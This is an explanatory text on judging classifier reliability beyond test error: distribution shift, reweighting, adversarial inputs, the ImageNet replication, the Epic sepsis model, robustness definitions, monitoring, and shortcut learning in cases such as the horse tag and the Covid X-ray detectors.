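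Overlapping groups make the prediction sets even larger. Barber and colleagues' method computes a threshold for each group a case belongs to and uses the highest. A sign that is both snowy and partly hidden therefore gets the larger of two sets. As the developer names more groups, easy cases will more often fall into a difficult group that enlarges their sets.

How many groups the developer can usefully protect depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups, a measure of richness that also appears in bounds on the generalization gap. If it is small compared with the number of calibration examples in the smallest protected group, the prediction sets are almost as small as this kind of method allows. If it is more than about twice the total number of examples, Barber and colleagues show that a slightly stronger form of the guarantee is no better than the crude solution. For example,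 a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If the developer wants to protect every large enough group that a single straight cut through the space of these numbers can separate from the rest, the VC dimension is 150,529, and 75,000 examples are too few to improve on the crude solution. A list of a few dozen named groups is far more manageable because its VC dimension is much smaller.

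She can also group cases by their correct label and calibrate each group separately. In the medical example, at least 95 percent of ill people would then have "ill" in their set, however rare the disease. But someone whose set contains only "ill" may still be unlikely to be ill, because false alarms from the many healthy people could again outnumber the real cases.

Each of these guarantees is still an average within its group. If the sets contain the correct label for 95 percent of snowy signs, the 5 percent where they omit it may be the most heavily covered signs. The developer can make heavy snow its own group, but she then needs at least another 19 images of it, and many more to make the sets small enough to use.

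## Test data that differ from the cases met in use

Every guarantee so far assumes that the test images and the images met in use come from the same distribution. Suppose a carmaker puts the road-sign classifier into cars for northern Norway, where snow covers 20 percent of signs in winter instead of 0.5 percent. On the test set, the classifier got 25 of the 50 snowy signs wrong and 75 of the other 9,950, or about 0.75 percent. If both rates stay the same, its error in a Norwegian winter is

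0.2 · 50% + 0.8 · 0.75% = 10.6%

Nothing about the classifier has changed, and 1 percent was a good estimate for the original mix of signs. Generalization error is an integral over a distribution P, so a different distribution Q gives a different value:

R_Q(f) = ∫ L(f(x), y) dQ(x, y)

A classifier therefore has a separate generalization error for each distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the test distribution and the deployment distribution, the one that produces the cases met in use. More test images from the original mix would only bring the estimate closer to 1 percent, which is not the classifier's error rate in Norway.

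### Reweighting the test examples

The developer can estimate the Norwegian error from her old test set by counting snowy images more heavily. She gives each image a weight equal to its probability in use divided by its probability under the test distribution:

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

R_Q(f) ≈ (1/n) · [w(x₁) · L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + w(xₙ) · L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

A snowy image gets a weight of 0.2/0.005 = 40, and any other image gets 0.8/0.995, or about 0.8. The 25 mistakes on snowy signs then count as 1,000 and the other 75 as about 60. The total of 1,060 on 10,000 images gives 10.6 percent again.

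The new estimate is much less precise, because it depends almost entirely on 50 images. Its standard deviation is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the original. About 470 random images from Norway would be as informative as the 10,000 reweighted ones. The method also assumes that the classifier misreads snowy signs equally often in both places. If Norwegian snow is deeper, the developer needs separate weights for light and heavy snow, and each weight will apply to even fewer images.

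Reweighting fails for cases that the test distribution never produces. Suppose she took all her test images in summer. Then p(x) is zero for every snowy image, so computing the weight would require dividing by zero, and she has no snowy images to apply it to. The signs without snow contribute about 0.6 points to the Norwegian error, and the snowy ones could add anything from 0 to 20 points, so the total could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 20.6 percent. More summer images won't narrow this range. She needs images of snowy signs, or a well-supported assumption about how the classifier handles them.

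### Four ways in which the cases can change

Snow changes the mix of cases but not what each sign means, and poor lighting can have a similar effect. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) mentions a model that diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it couldn't grade many of the photographs because of poor lighting.

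A second kind of shift changes how the label depends on the input. In 2020, a dry cough and loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19, but by the end of 2022 the virus had mutated and they were less typical, so the same symptoms gave a different probability of infection. Reweighting old patients by their symptoms can't correct for this because their labels reflect the old probabilities, so the developer has to collect new labels.

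Using a classifier can also change the cases it is given, which researchers call performativity. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that estimated the risk that loan applicants would default. It treated different groups fairly at first, but after a few months it assigned higher interest rates to marginalized groups, because more privileged applicants had learned to game it. Here the deployment distribution depends on the classifier, so retraining may change it again. Theorists have found equilibrium points at which a model performs well and causes no further shift, but these exist only under demanding conditions.

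In the fourth kind, an opponent chooses the inputs in order to cause errors.

### Errors that someone can seek out

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often very slightly, to make a classifier get it wrong. In one case that Freiesleben and Grote cite, noise too faint for people to see made a classifier label moles as malignant tumours with high confidence.

Adversarial noise has to be finely tuned, since random noise of the same strength does far less harm, so a camera will almost never produce it by accident. If adversarial images make up one case in a trillion under the test distribution, they add practically nothing to R(f), and a random test will almost never contain one. But almost every ordinary image may have an adversarial image very close to it, so an opponent who can alter the input may be able to cause an error nearly every time.

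If an opponent can choose any change d from some allowed set, the relevant quantity uses the largest loss he can cause on each image:

R_adv(f) = ∫ max over allowed d of L(f(x + d), y) dP(x, y)

A tester can estimate a classifier's error rate under attack by attacking her own test images, but her estimate may be too low because a stronger attack might succeed where hers failed. Keeping the classifier secret offers limited protection, since attacks designed for one model often work on others. Freiesleben and Grote report that common defences tend to stop only certain attacks and may lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

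How much attacks matter depends on whether anyone has a motive and an opportunity to carry them out. They are a serious concern for self-driving cars, but usually not for an epidemiologist who uses a model to estimate the spread of a virus.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

Accuracy can fall substantially even when researchers try hard to keep the distribution the same. It did on the ImageNet test set that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They repeated the original procedure, starting with a search of the same website, Flickr, for photographs from a similar period. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then looked at grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given object. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easy the image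 is to recognize.

The new set had 10,000 images, ten per category, with selection frequencies matched to those of the original images. The best classifier on the old set fell from 82.9 percent accuracy to 72.2 percent on the new one. Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts:

drop = effect of reusing the old test set + effect of a different distribution + chance

With 10,000 images, chance explains at most about 1 point of the drop in accuracy. Reuse of the old test set should have inflated the scores of recent classifiers most, since researchers had tuned them on it for longest. But the ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that reuse could still have inflated every score by the same amount, but they concluded that a difference in distribution was the main cause. They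 also showed how much accuracy depended on which images they chose from the same pool.

| How they chose ten images per category | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| From images that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The images that workers selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

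All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs. Recht and colleagues took the results to mean that classifiers struggle with slightly harder images. But the old images had an average selection frequency of 71 percent, so the matched set should have been no harder.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the matching itself went wrong because selection frequencies based on only about ten workers per image are noisy. They compare this to matching fair coins to coins that always land heads. If we flip every fair coin ten times, about one in a thousand will land heads each time and look like a match, but its chance of heads on the next flip is still only one half. Similarly, the Flickr pool contained many images that were hard to recognize, and some of them got high selection frequencies by luck. The old ImageNet images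 had already passed a quality filter, so their high frequencies were less likely to be luck.

To test this, Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to new workers, 40 per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the old images and 80.7 percent for the new ones, so the new images were harder. They then estimated how accurate the classifiers would be if the new set had the same true selection frequencies as the old. This is a form of reweighting, and the noise complicates it too. Using the new measurements without further correction reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Two methods of correcting for the remaining noise reduced it to 4.6 points and 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

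Their explanation is convincing, partly because they found the bias in the original data too. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop grew from about 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise is the cause. Their correction weakens one argument against test-set reuse as a cause of the drop, because it reduces the gain on the new set for each point gained on the old one from 1.13 points to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. There is still no sign that later classifiers had overfitted more.

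Both groups' results are a problem for a developer who relies on one test score. Images collected in a careful attempt to reproduce a distribution differed from it enough to lower accuracy by several points, even though the available check suggested that the new images were slightly easier.

### A sepsis model in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the hospitalizations.

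Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the model's AUC was only 0.63 (guessing gives 0.5), substantially worse than Epic had reported. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model detected 33 percent of sepsis cases and that 12 percent of its alerts were correct. Of 10,000 such hospitalizations, about 700 would involve sepsis. The model would miss about 470 of those cases and raise about 1,900 alerts, of which about 230 would be correct.

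The poor result may also be due to a different definition of sepsis, not just the new hospital. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, while his team used a clinical definition. So both the patients and the labels differed between the two evaluations, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. The clinical definition matters more to a doctor, so a good score based on billing codes offers little reassurance.

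Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Each system had first adjusted the model using data from its own past patients. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model detected 60 percent of sepsis cases.

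| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 across the sites, and the second version did better at every site. Epic's own AUC figures for the second version, 0.83 to 0.86, were a fair guide to its average performance but a less reliable one to its performance at a particular hospital. A threshold of 37 detects 60 percent of cases at Emory, but the threshold has to be 14 to detect the same share at Michigan.

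The AUC may vary partly because patients with sepsis are easier to tell from those without it at some hospitals. At Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUC was highest, half of all visits lasted about five hours or less, so many of the patients without sepsis may have been only mildly ill. The test also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, who made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10 percent at Emory.

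### When accuracy on old and new data rises together

There is good evidence that ordinary test scores remain useful after a shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and compared their accuracy on data from the training distribution and from other distributions. After a rescaling that stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent, the results often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.6 percent of the variation between models on the original and rebuilt ImageNet sets, and 98.4 percent on satellite images, where the new images were several years newer and the researchers measured accuracy in the worst region. Changing a model's size or the amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

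So a developer who improves her classifier on the old distribution will often improve it on the new one too, but its accuracy on the two will usually differ. Recht and colleagues fitted a formula by which a classifier with 80 percent accuracy on the old ImageNet set would have about 69 percent on the new one. They needed labelled images from the new set to fit it, and a developer who has such images can measure her own classifier on them. The correlation between old and new accuracy helps her choose between classifiers, but doesn't show whether the best one is good enough.

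The correlation also doesn't always hold. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals, then tested them on samples from another hospital that used different staining and imaging methods. Among models with 95 percent accuracy on samples from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove this spread. A developer with data from only the training hospitals couldn't have told which of these models would do well at the new one.

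Better accuracy on the original distribution can even go with worse accuracy on a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that this can happen when some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label. A model may use these features to memorize the wrong labels. This may reduce accuracy only slightly while the features keep their usual values, but much more once they change. Wrong labels are common enough to make this a practical concern, although the result does not establish how often the reversal happens. The result also complicates Feldman's case for memorization, which concerned new cases from the same distribution.

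### Robustness as stability under stated changes

People often call a classifier robust without saying what it withstands. Freiesleben and Grote's definition requires four things:

- a target, which should stay stable, such as the error rate
- a modifier, which may change, such as the deployment distribution
- a domain, meaning the range of changes to consider
- a tolerance, meaning how much the target may change

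If T is the target and M the modifier, T is robust when

distance between T and (T after setting M to m) ≤ tolerance, for every m in the domain

For the road-sign classifier, the target could be the error rate, the modifier the share of snowy signs, the domain shares up to 20 percent, and the tolerance 2 percentage points. The classifier isn't robust in this sense, because its error rises by 9.6 points when 20 percent of the signs are snowy. It is robust if the domain only goes up to 4.5 percent, because its error then stays just below 3 percent.

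All changes within the domain count equally, however unlikely they are. Suppose a winter has a 1 in 100 chance of 20 percent snow and otherwise has the usual 0.5 percent. The expected error is only about 1.1 percent, but the classifier still fails the robustness test because the snowier winter is possible.

Freiesleben and Grote argue that low error on the original distribution is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The formula alone doesn't make it necessary, because a useless classifier that guesses at random also satisfies it by keeping a stable error rate as conditions change. They answer that robustness is relative to performance under training conditions, and that there is little point in analysing it until this performance is good enough.

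The definition makes claims about robustness testable, but someone has to choose the domain. Freiesleben and Grote point out that requiring robustness to every possible distribution makes little sense, because there are always some on which a model does worse. A developer who never thinks of snow will leave it out of the domain, and her classifier may pass a robustness test that doesn't include it. Grote and colleagues observe that making a model robust typically involves trial and error, with knowledge of the field, tests on outside data and repeated retraining.

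Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) argues that using accuracy to measure robustness lacks a theoretical justification, and proposes posterior agreement, a measure that needs no labels. They report that it distinguishes between models better than accuracy does. This measure could be useful where labels are scarce, but a user still needs labels to find out how often the classifier is wrong.

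### Error over the deployment distribution

Much of this trouble seems to disappear if the sufficiency claim is about error on the deployment distribution Q, the distribution of cases the classifier will be used on. The claim is then that people can rely on the classifier if R_Q(f) is low enough. The Norwegian carmaker's mistake was to use an estimate of R_P(f) instead.

A classifier's expected error on the cases it will be used on is the right measure of its average performance, and distribution shift can't make it misleading because it already includes the shift. Like any average, it can still hide rare dangerous errors and poor performance on some groups. But the main difficulty is that a developer has to decide whether to release the classifier before it is used on those cases, so she has no random sample of them.

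She can use theory to limit the difference without labels from Q. Miller and colleagues cite bounds of the form

|R_P(f) − R_Q(f)| ≤ d(P, Q)

Here d can be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of cases. If only the share of snowy signs changes, from 0.5 to 20 percent, the distance is 19.5 percentage points. The bound then allows an error of up to 20.5 percent in Norway, almost twice the 10.6 percent that reweighting gives. To use the bound, she must also know how far apart the distributions are, which for photographs is usually as hard to measure as the error itself.

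A trial run is more practical. The car can record the classifier's answers without acting on them, while people label a random sample of the images. The four health systems did something similar with Epic's first model, which kept scoring patients in the background after the second version took over the alerts. With a few thousand labelled cases, a developer can measure the average error on the roads or patients seen during the trial fairly accurately.

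But a trial in autumn includes no winter cases. A silent trial also can't show how people will react to the classifier's decisions, because the classifier doesn't make any during the trial. An attacker may wait until the classifier is in use. So the carmaker can measure R_Q(f) in advance only if it has good reason to think that later cases will resemble those in the trial.

### Monitoring and abstaining

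A developer who can't measure the deployment error in advance can monitor it during use. Suppose people check 100 random road-sign images a day, and she raises an alarm when the classifier gets at least five wrong. At an error rate of 1 percent, she gets a false alarm about once in 290 days. If the rate jumps to 10.6 percent, she has about a 98 percent chance of noticing on the first day. A rise from 1 to 1.1 percent is much harder to detect, because she would need about 40,000 checked images, more than a year's worth, before the difference was twice the standard deviation of the measured error rate.

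Monitoring error requires correct labels, which can be slow to arrive. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. Without labels, a developer can still monitor the inputs, for instance by tracking the share of snowy images and updating her weights. This gives early warning when the mix of cases changes, but it can miss a change in how the labels depend on the inputs. For example, patients could report the same symptoms as before, but those symptoms could now indicate a different illness. Monitoring also detects a problem only after it has begun, which may be too late if the first error, such as a missed stop sign, causes a crash.

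A classifier can avoid some of those first errors by abstaining when an input is unlike its training examples or its uncertainty is high, so that a person or another system takes over. If the road-sign classifier declined every snowy sign in Norway, its error on the remaining signs would be about 0.75 percent, but it would leave a fifth of all signs unread. The car would need a map or an attentive driver for those signs. The Thai clinics had a similar problem when the model couldn't grade many of their photographs.

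The rule for abstaining can also fail. A developer tests it on the unfamiliar images she has, but the program that detects such images may miss others. Opponents can exploit this. The classifier that wrongly labelled moles as malignant did so with high confidence, so a rule that declined only uncertain cases would not have caught those errors.

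## Correct answers that rest on the wrong features

A classifier that abstains on unfamiliar cases can still fail on ordinary-looking ones if it relies on shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data but has no lasting connection with what the label means. Distribution shift exposes shortcuts, but a developer who finds out which features her classifier uses may be able to foresee the failure.

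### Two classifiers with the same test error

Suppose two road-sign classifiers each make 100 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. One reads every sign. The other answers "stop" whenever it sees the sort of junction where stop signs usually stand, and reads the sign only when there is no such junction, without ever answering "stop". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Both classifiers have a test error of 1 percent.
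2. One of them recognizes stop signs by a shortcut, the junction behind the sign.
3. The shortcut leads to wrong answers only where it fails, for example when a stop sign stands away from a junction. Such images are rare in the test data.
4. The test error counts mistakes, whatever led to the answers. It therefore can't show which of the two classifiers the developer has.

Wherever the two classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so they can disagree on at most 200 of the test images. Nothing limits their disagreement in use. Suppose a city is digging up its streets, and 5 percent of the signs a car meets are temporary stop signs away from any junction. If the second classifier misses all of these, its error is

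0.95 · 1% + 0.05 · 100% = 5.95%

The first classifier still errs on about 1 percent.

A careful developer might spot the difference by looking through the 100 mistakes, since many of the second classifier's mistakes would be on images of a stop sign without a junction or a junction without a stop sign. This works only if the test set contains such images. If every stop sign in the test distribution stands at that sort of junction and no other sign does, the two classifiers could give the same answer to every image, and then no test set from that distribution, however large, would reveal the difference.

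Researchers often call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that caused a sensation around 1900 because he could supposedly count. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans was reacting to his questioners' facial expressions, and he couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face.

### The horse classifier that read a source tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 categories of object. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that computes statistics of small image patches and separates the categories with a linear rule. On horses, the network had an average precision of 81.6 percent and the older classifier 80.5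 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, a line of copyright text, near the bottom left corner. The tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the deep network's prediction stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier classified the picture as a horse.

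The tag can't explain most of the classifier's success, because four-fifths of the horse photographs didn't have one. Many of the untagged photographs showed riding competitions, and the classifier used the hurdles to identify horses. It recognized boats largely by the water below them, and classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

The deep network averaged 72.1 percent on the test across the 20 categories, compared with 60.0 for the older classifier. But horses were the older classifier's fourth-best category, so the test scores gave no reason to suspect its results on them.

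These shortcuts are easy to learn because an object's surroundings carry a lot of information about it. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that networks trained only on the backgrounds of photographs picked the correct category out of nine about 40 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. A learning algorithm also has no information about which features people would object to. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) makes this point about a different kind of model, which also learned to react to the tags on the horse photographs.

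### How a heatmap is made

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag with a heatmap, a picture that shows how much each part of an image contributed to a classifier's answer. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the classifier's score f(x) for a category among the d pixels or other input features:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

In a deep network, the calculation starts from the output and works backwards one layer at a time. Each unit passes its share of the score to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. In the simplest version, unit j receives

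R_j = Σₖ ( zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ ) · Rₖ

where zⱼₖ is the amount that unit j added to the input of unit k in the next layer. Suppose the score for "horse" is 10, and two units in the layer below supplied 70 and 30 percent of it. They receive 7 and 3, and divide these among the units below them in turn. At the last step the shares reach the pixels, and a program colours each pixel by its share. For the horse photographs, the deep network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, and the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest on the tag.

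Wojciech Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller, who both worked on the horse study, argue in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that Clever Hans classifiers do well on their test sets but will certainly fail in the real world, and that in the extreme case a single heatmap can expose the fault. Test error can't expose it, because a correct answer counts the same whether the classifier relied on the horse or the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues likewise write that error rates are often not enough to judge whether a classifier is reliable.

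People can't inspect thousands of heatmaps, so the researchers also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps automatically. For the horse photographs, it found four groups: a horse with its rider, hurdles and similar surroundings, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures. It also revealed that the deep network was using the margins of photographs to recognize aeroplanes. The network needs square images, so a program had filled in the margins by repeating the pixels at the edges, which usually produced plain blue bands on aeroplane photographs. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand.

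### Covid detectors that recognized where an X-ray came from

Early in the Covid pandemic, many developers trained models on X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) imitated these models by training networks on ChestX-ray14, which contains no Covid X-rays, and 408 Covid X-rays that a GitHub project had gathered from publications and websites. They also built a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, where the Covid and non-Covid X-rays came from more similar sources.

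DeGrave and colleagues tested networks trained on each of two X-ray collections. On held-out X-rays from the collection they had trained on, the networks had an AUC above 0.99. On the other collection, the AUC was 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing in one case and 60 percent in the other. Because the AUC fell in both directions, training on the more uniform Spanish collection didn't prevent the problem.

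DeGrave and colleagues checked whether something other than shortcuts could explain the drop in performance at new hospitals. Simpler models did no better there. The drop also persisted when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid in it, so Covid patients with clear lungs weren't the cause.

The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the edges of the image or the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. In one test, swapping these letters between an X-ray with Covid and one without raised the network's predicted probability of Covid for the patient without it from about one in a million to about one half (log odds of −13.86 to −0.01). Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had such a large effect. The probability for the Covid patient fell much less, from nearly 100 percent to about 99. Because this is a single pair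 of images, it shows that the letters can matter a great deal, but not how much they matter on average.

Some shortcuts may also work in new hospitals. If more men than women in both collections had Covid, a network could gain accuracy on both by recognizing a patient's sex, which networks can do well from X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues infer that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease. Their inference is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining performance came from shared shortcuts.

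The harm to patients was probably small. According to the Allen School (2021), the researchers' computer science school, several hospitals had installed one of the faulty models, but it was unclear whether they used it for treatment. One of the researchers thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, because doctors normally diagnose Covid with a laboratory test. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable X-ray models.

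Better data can remove at least some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19* uses programs that each check for one suspect property, such as sharpness. If such a program can distinguish a collection's Covid X-rays from the others, the collection contains that shortcut. The programs found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

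### Shortcuts inherited from an earlier model

Developers with little data often start from a model already trained on a huge collection without category labels. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues started from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and their captions. They merged 2,597 NIH X-rays, from the same source as ChestX-ray14, with 535 from the GitHub project. Unlike DeGrave and colleagues, they included GitHub X-rays of patients without Covid.

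Their classifier had a balanced accuracy of 88.6 percent. It was right about all 45 NIH images in the test set, but gave false alarms on 40 percent of the 25 GitHub images without Covid (95 percent interval about 21 to 61 percent). A program with no ability to read lungs could have scored 82 percent on this test by recognizing the source and answering "Covid" for every GitHub image and no others.

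Kauffmann and colleagues traced the problem to PubMedCLIP using heatmaps that show why a model treats two images as similar. In the pairs of Covid X-rays they show, the model matched the images by the writing on them. CLIP had the same weakness. When they pasted a logo onto photographs of trucks, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 percent, while that of an ordinary supervised network fell by only 0.6 points. Because many developers build on the same model, one shortcut can spread to many classifiers, and each developer may still see a good test score.

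A shortcut can also fail when the images get better. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple program that looks for manufacturing defects by comparing each photograph with pictures of sound products. The program relied partly on fine-grained noise. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which removed this noise, the program missed 26 percent of defects, up from 4 percent.

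### Equal test error and different behaviour

The same training procedure can produce both a classifier that reads the stop sign and one that relies on the junction. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on the test set but behave differently in use. Stress tests can reveal these differences by using inputs chosen to make the classifiers disagree, such as stop signs away from junctions.

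If two rules fit the training data equally well, the data don't determine which one the network will learn. The result may depend on chance, since training usually starts from random numbers and goes through the examples in a random order, or on a general tendency of the algorithm. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that networks tend to prefer features that are easy to fit, such as a line of text rather than a horse.

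The tumour classifiers were equally accurate at their training hospitals, but their accuracy at a new hospital ranged from chance level to 95 percent. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and colleagues trained and examined hundreds of models because one set of instructions can produce a whole range of them. A carmaker that retrains its road-sign classifier therefore can't assume that the new version will pass the stress tests that the old one passed, even if both have the same test error.

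### When the background of a road sign matters

A correlated background doesn't always harm a classifier much. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this on road signs in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*. They rendered six datasets of German signs in 82 categories, each with 41,000 training and 49,200 test images. In three, each sign appeared where it usually stands, so a warning about deer had a rural background. The other three had random backgrounds. The table gives the error rates of one network, ConvNeXt-Small, for signs seen from the front, averaged over three training runs.

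| Training backgrounds | Error with usual backgrounds | Error with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.12% | 0.20% |
| Random | 0.13% | 0.17% |

The network trained on usual backgrounds made about two-thirds more errors when the backgrounds became random, but that was fewer than one extra error per 1,000 images. The network trained on random backgrounds showed about half that increase, so reliance on the background can't explain all of it. In tests on usual backgrounds, training on usual backgrounds gave a slight advantage for every network and camera angle.

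The effect was probably small because the traffic signs were easy to read and the backgrounds were only urban or rural, so knowing the background narrows the 82 categories only to about half. In the Covid X-rays, the label could be predicted perfectly from the source, and the disease was hard to see. Sielemann and colleagues suggest adding snow, fog and other difficult conditions to the datasets. A network might depend more on the background when snow hides the sign.

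### Reading heatmaps correctly

Developers often take a heatmap bright on the object as evidence of a healthy classifier, and one bright on the background as evidence of shortcuts. Sielemann and colleagues tested this by computing how much importance two common heatmap methods placed on the traffic sign. For the network in the table, Kernel SHAP put 66 percent on the sign after training on random backgrounds and 63 percent after training on usual ones, as expected. Grad-CAM gave the opposite order, with 55 percent after random backgrounds and 59 percent after usual ones.

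After training on random backgrounds, ResNet50, an older network, had 92 percent of its Grad-CAM importance on the sign, compared with 55 percent for ConvNeXt-Small, but made slightly more errors. Networks also had less importance on the background when all the signs they had to distinguish had the same shape, probably because recognizing a triangle requires detecting where it ends, which is a legitimate use of the background.

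Heatmaps are generally hard to check because nobody knows in advance which features a network uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) avoids this problem by placing simple shapes on unrelated, crowded backgrounds, so a correct heatmap should highlight only the shape. A heatmap method that works on these pictures may work less well on photographs.

Interpreting even an accurate heatmap requires knowing which features are relevant. A radiologist can see that the letters on an X-ray aren't a sign of Covid, but when a heatmap highlights part of a lung, she may not know whether the network has detected disease or a difference in contrast. When researchers hope a classifier will discover something new, an unfamiliar feature could be a shortcut or a discovery.

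The cut-and-paste experiments are better evidence than the heatmaps that prompted them. The experiments change one feature and leave the rest of the image alone, so they show directly whether the classifier's answer depends on that feature.

### Shortcuts that never fail

If stop signs always stood at one sort of junction and no other signs did, a passenger would be as safe with a classifier that relied on the junction as with one that relied on the sign. So a shortcut matters only if it may fail. Samek and Müller predict that it certainly will, which is too strong as a general rule. Sielemann and colleagues also conclude that attention to the background isn't a fault in itself.

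But the developer then needs a reason to expect the shortcut to keep working, and the test error doesn't give her one. She has a reason to expect the sign itself to keep working as a feature, because road authorities put up stop signs for drivers to read, but they have no similar reason to keep stop signs at junctions. An opponent who knows the shortcut can also exploit it, as the tag on the sports car shows.

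A shortcut can also make accurate answers less useful. If a Covid detector relies partly on recognizing a patient's sex, its accuracy may hold up in every hospital. But the doctor already knows the patient's sex, so she would count the same information twice if she treated the detector's answer as independent evidence.

### Correcting a classifier that uses a shortcut

A developer who has found a shortcut can try to remove it. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) proposes training on images with exchanged backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicts the label. The method assumes that the object alone determines the label, and wouldn't help with a sticker on the sign itself. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of CLIP that reacted most strongly to text, which raised its accuracy on trucks with the pasted logo from 80.5 to 85.0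 percent. Blurring the images restored most of the performance the defect detector had lost.

Delzer and Bender compared five methods on artificial and real images, with little data and very strong shortcuts:

- Group DRO trains the classifier to reduce its error on the worst group, such as stop signs without a junction.
- DFR retrains only the last layer, on a small set in which all groups are equally common.
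- P-ClArC removes the shortcut from the network's internal representation of an image.
- RR-ClArC penalizes the network during training for being sensitive to the shortcut.
- CFKD generates altered versions of images that would change the network's answer, and adds them to the training data.

The last three use explanation methods and generally did better than the first two. CFKD was the most consistently effective. Bender helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Delzer and Bender also mention earlier comparisons in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the leading correction methods.

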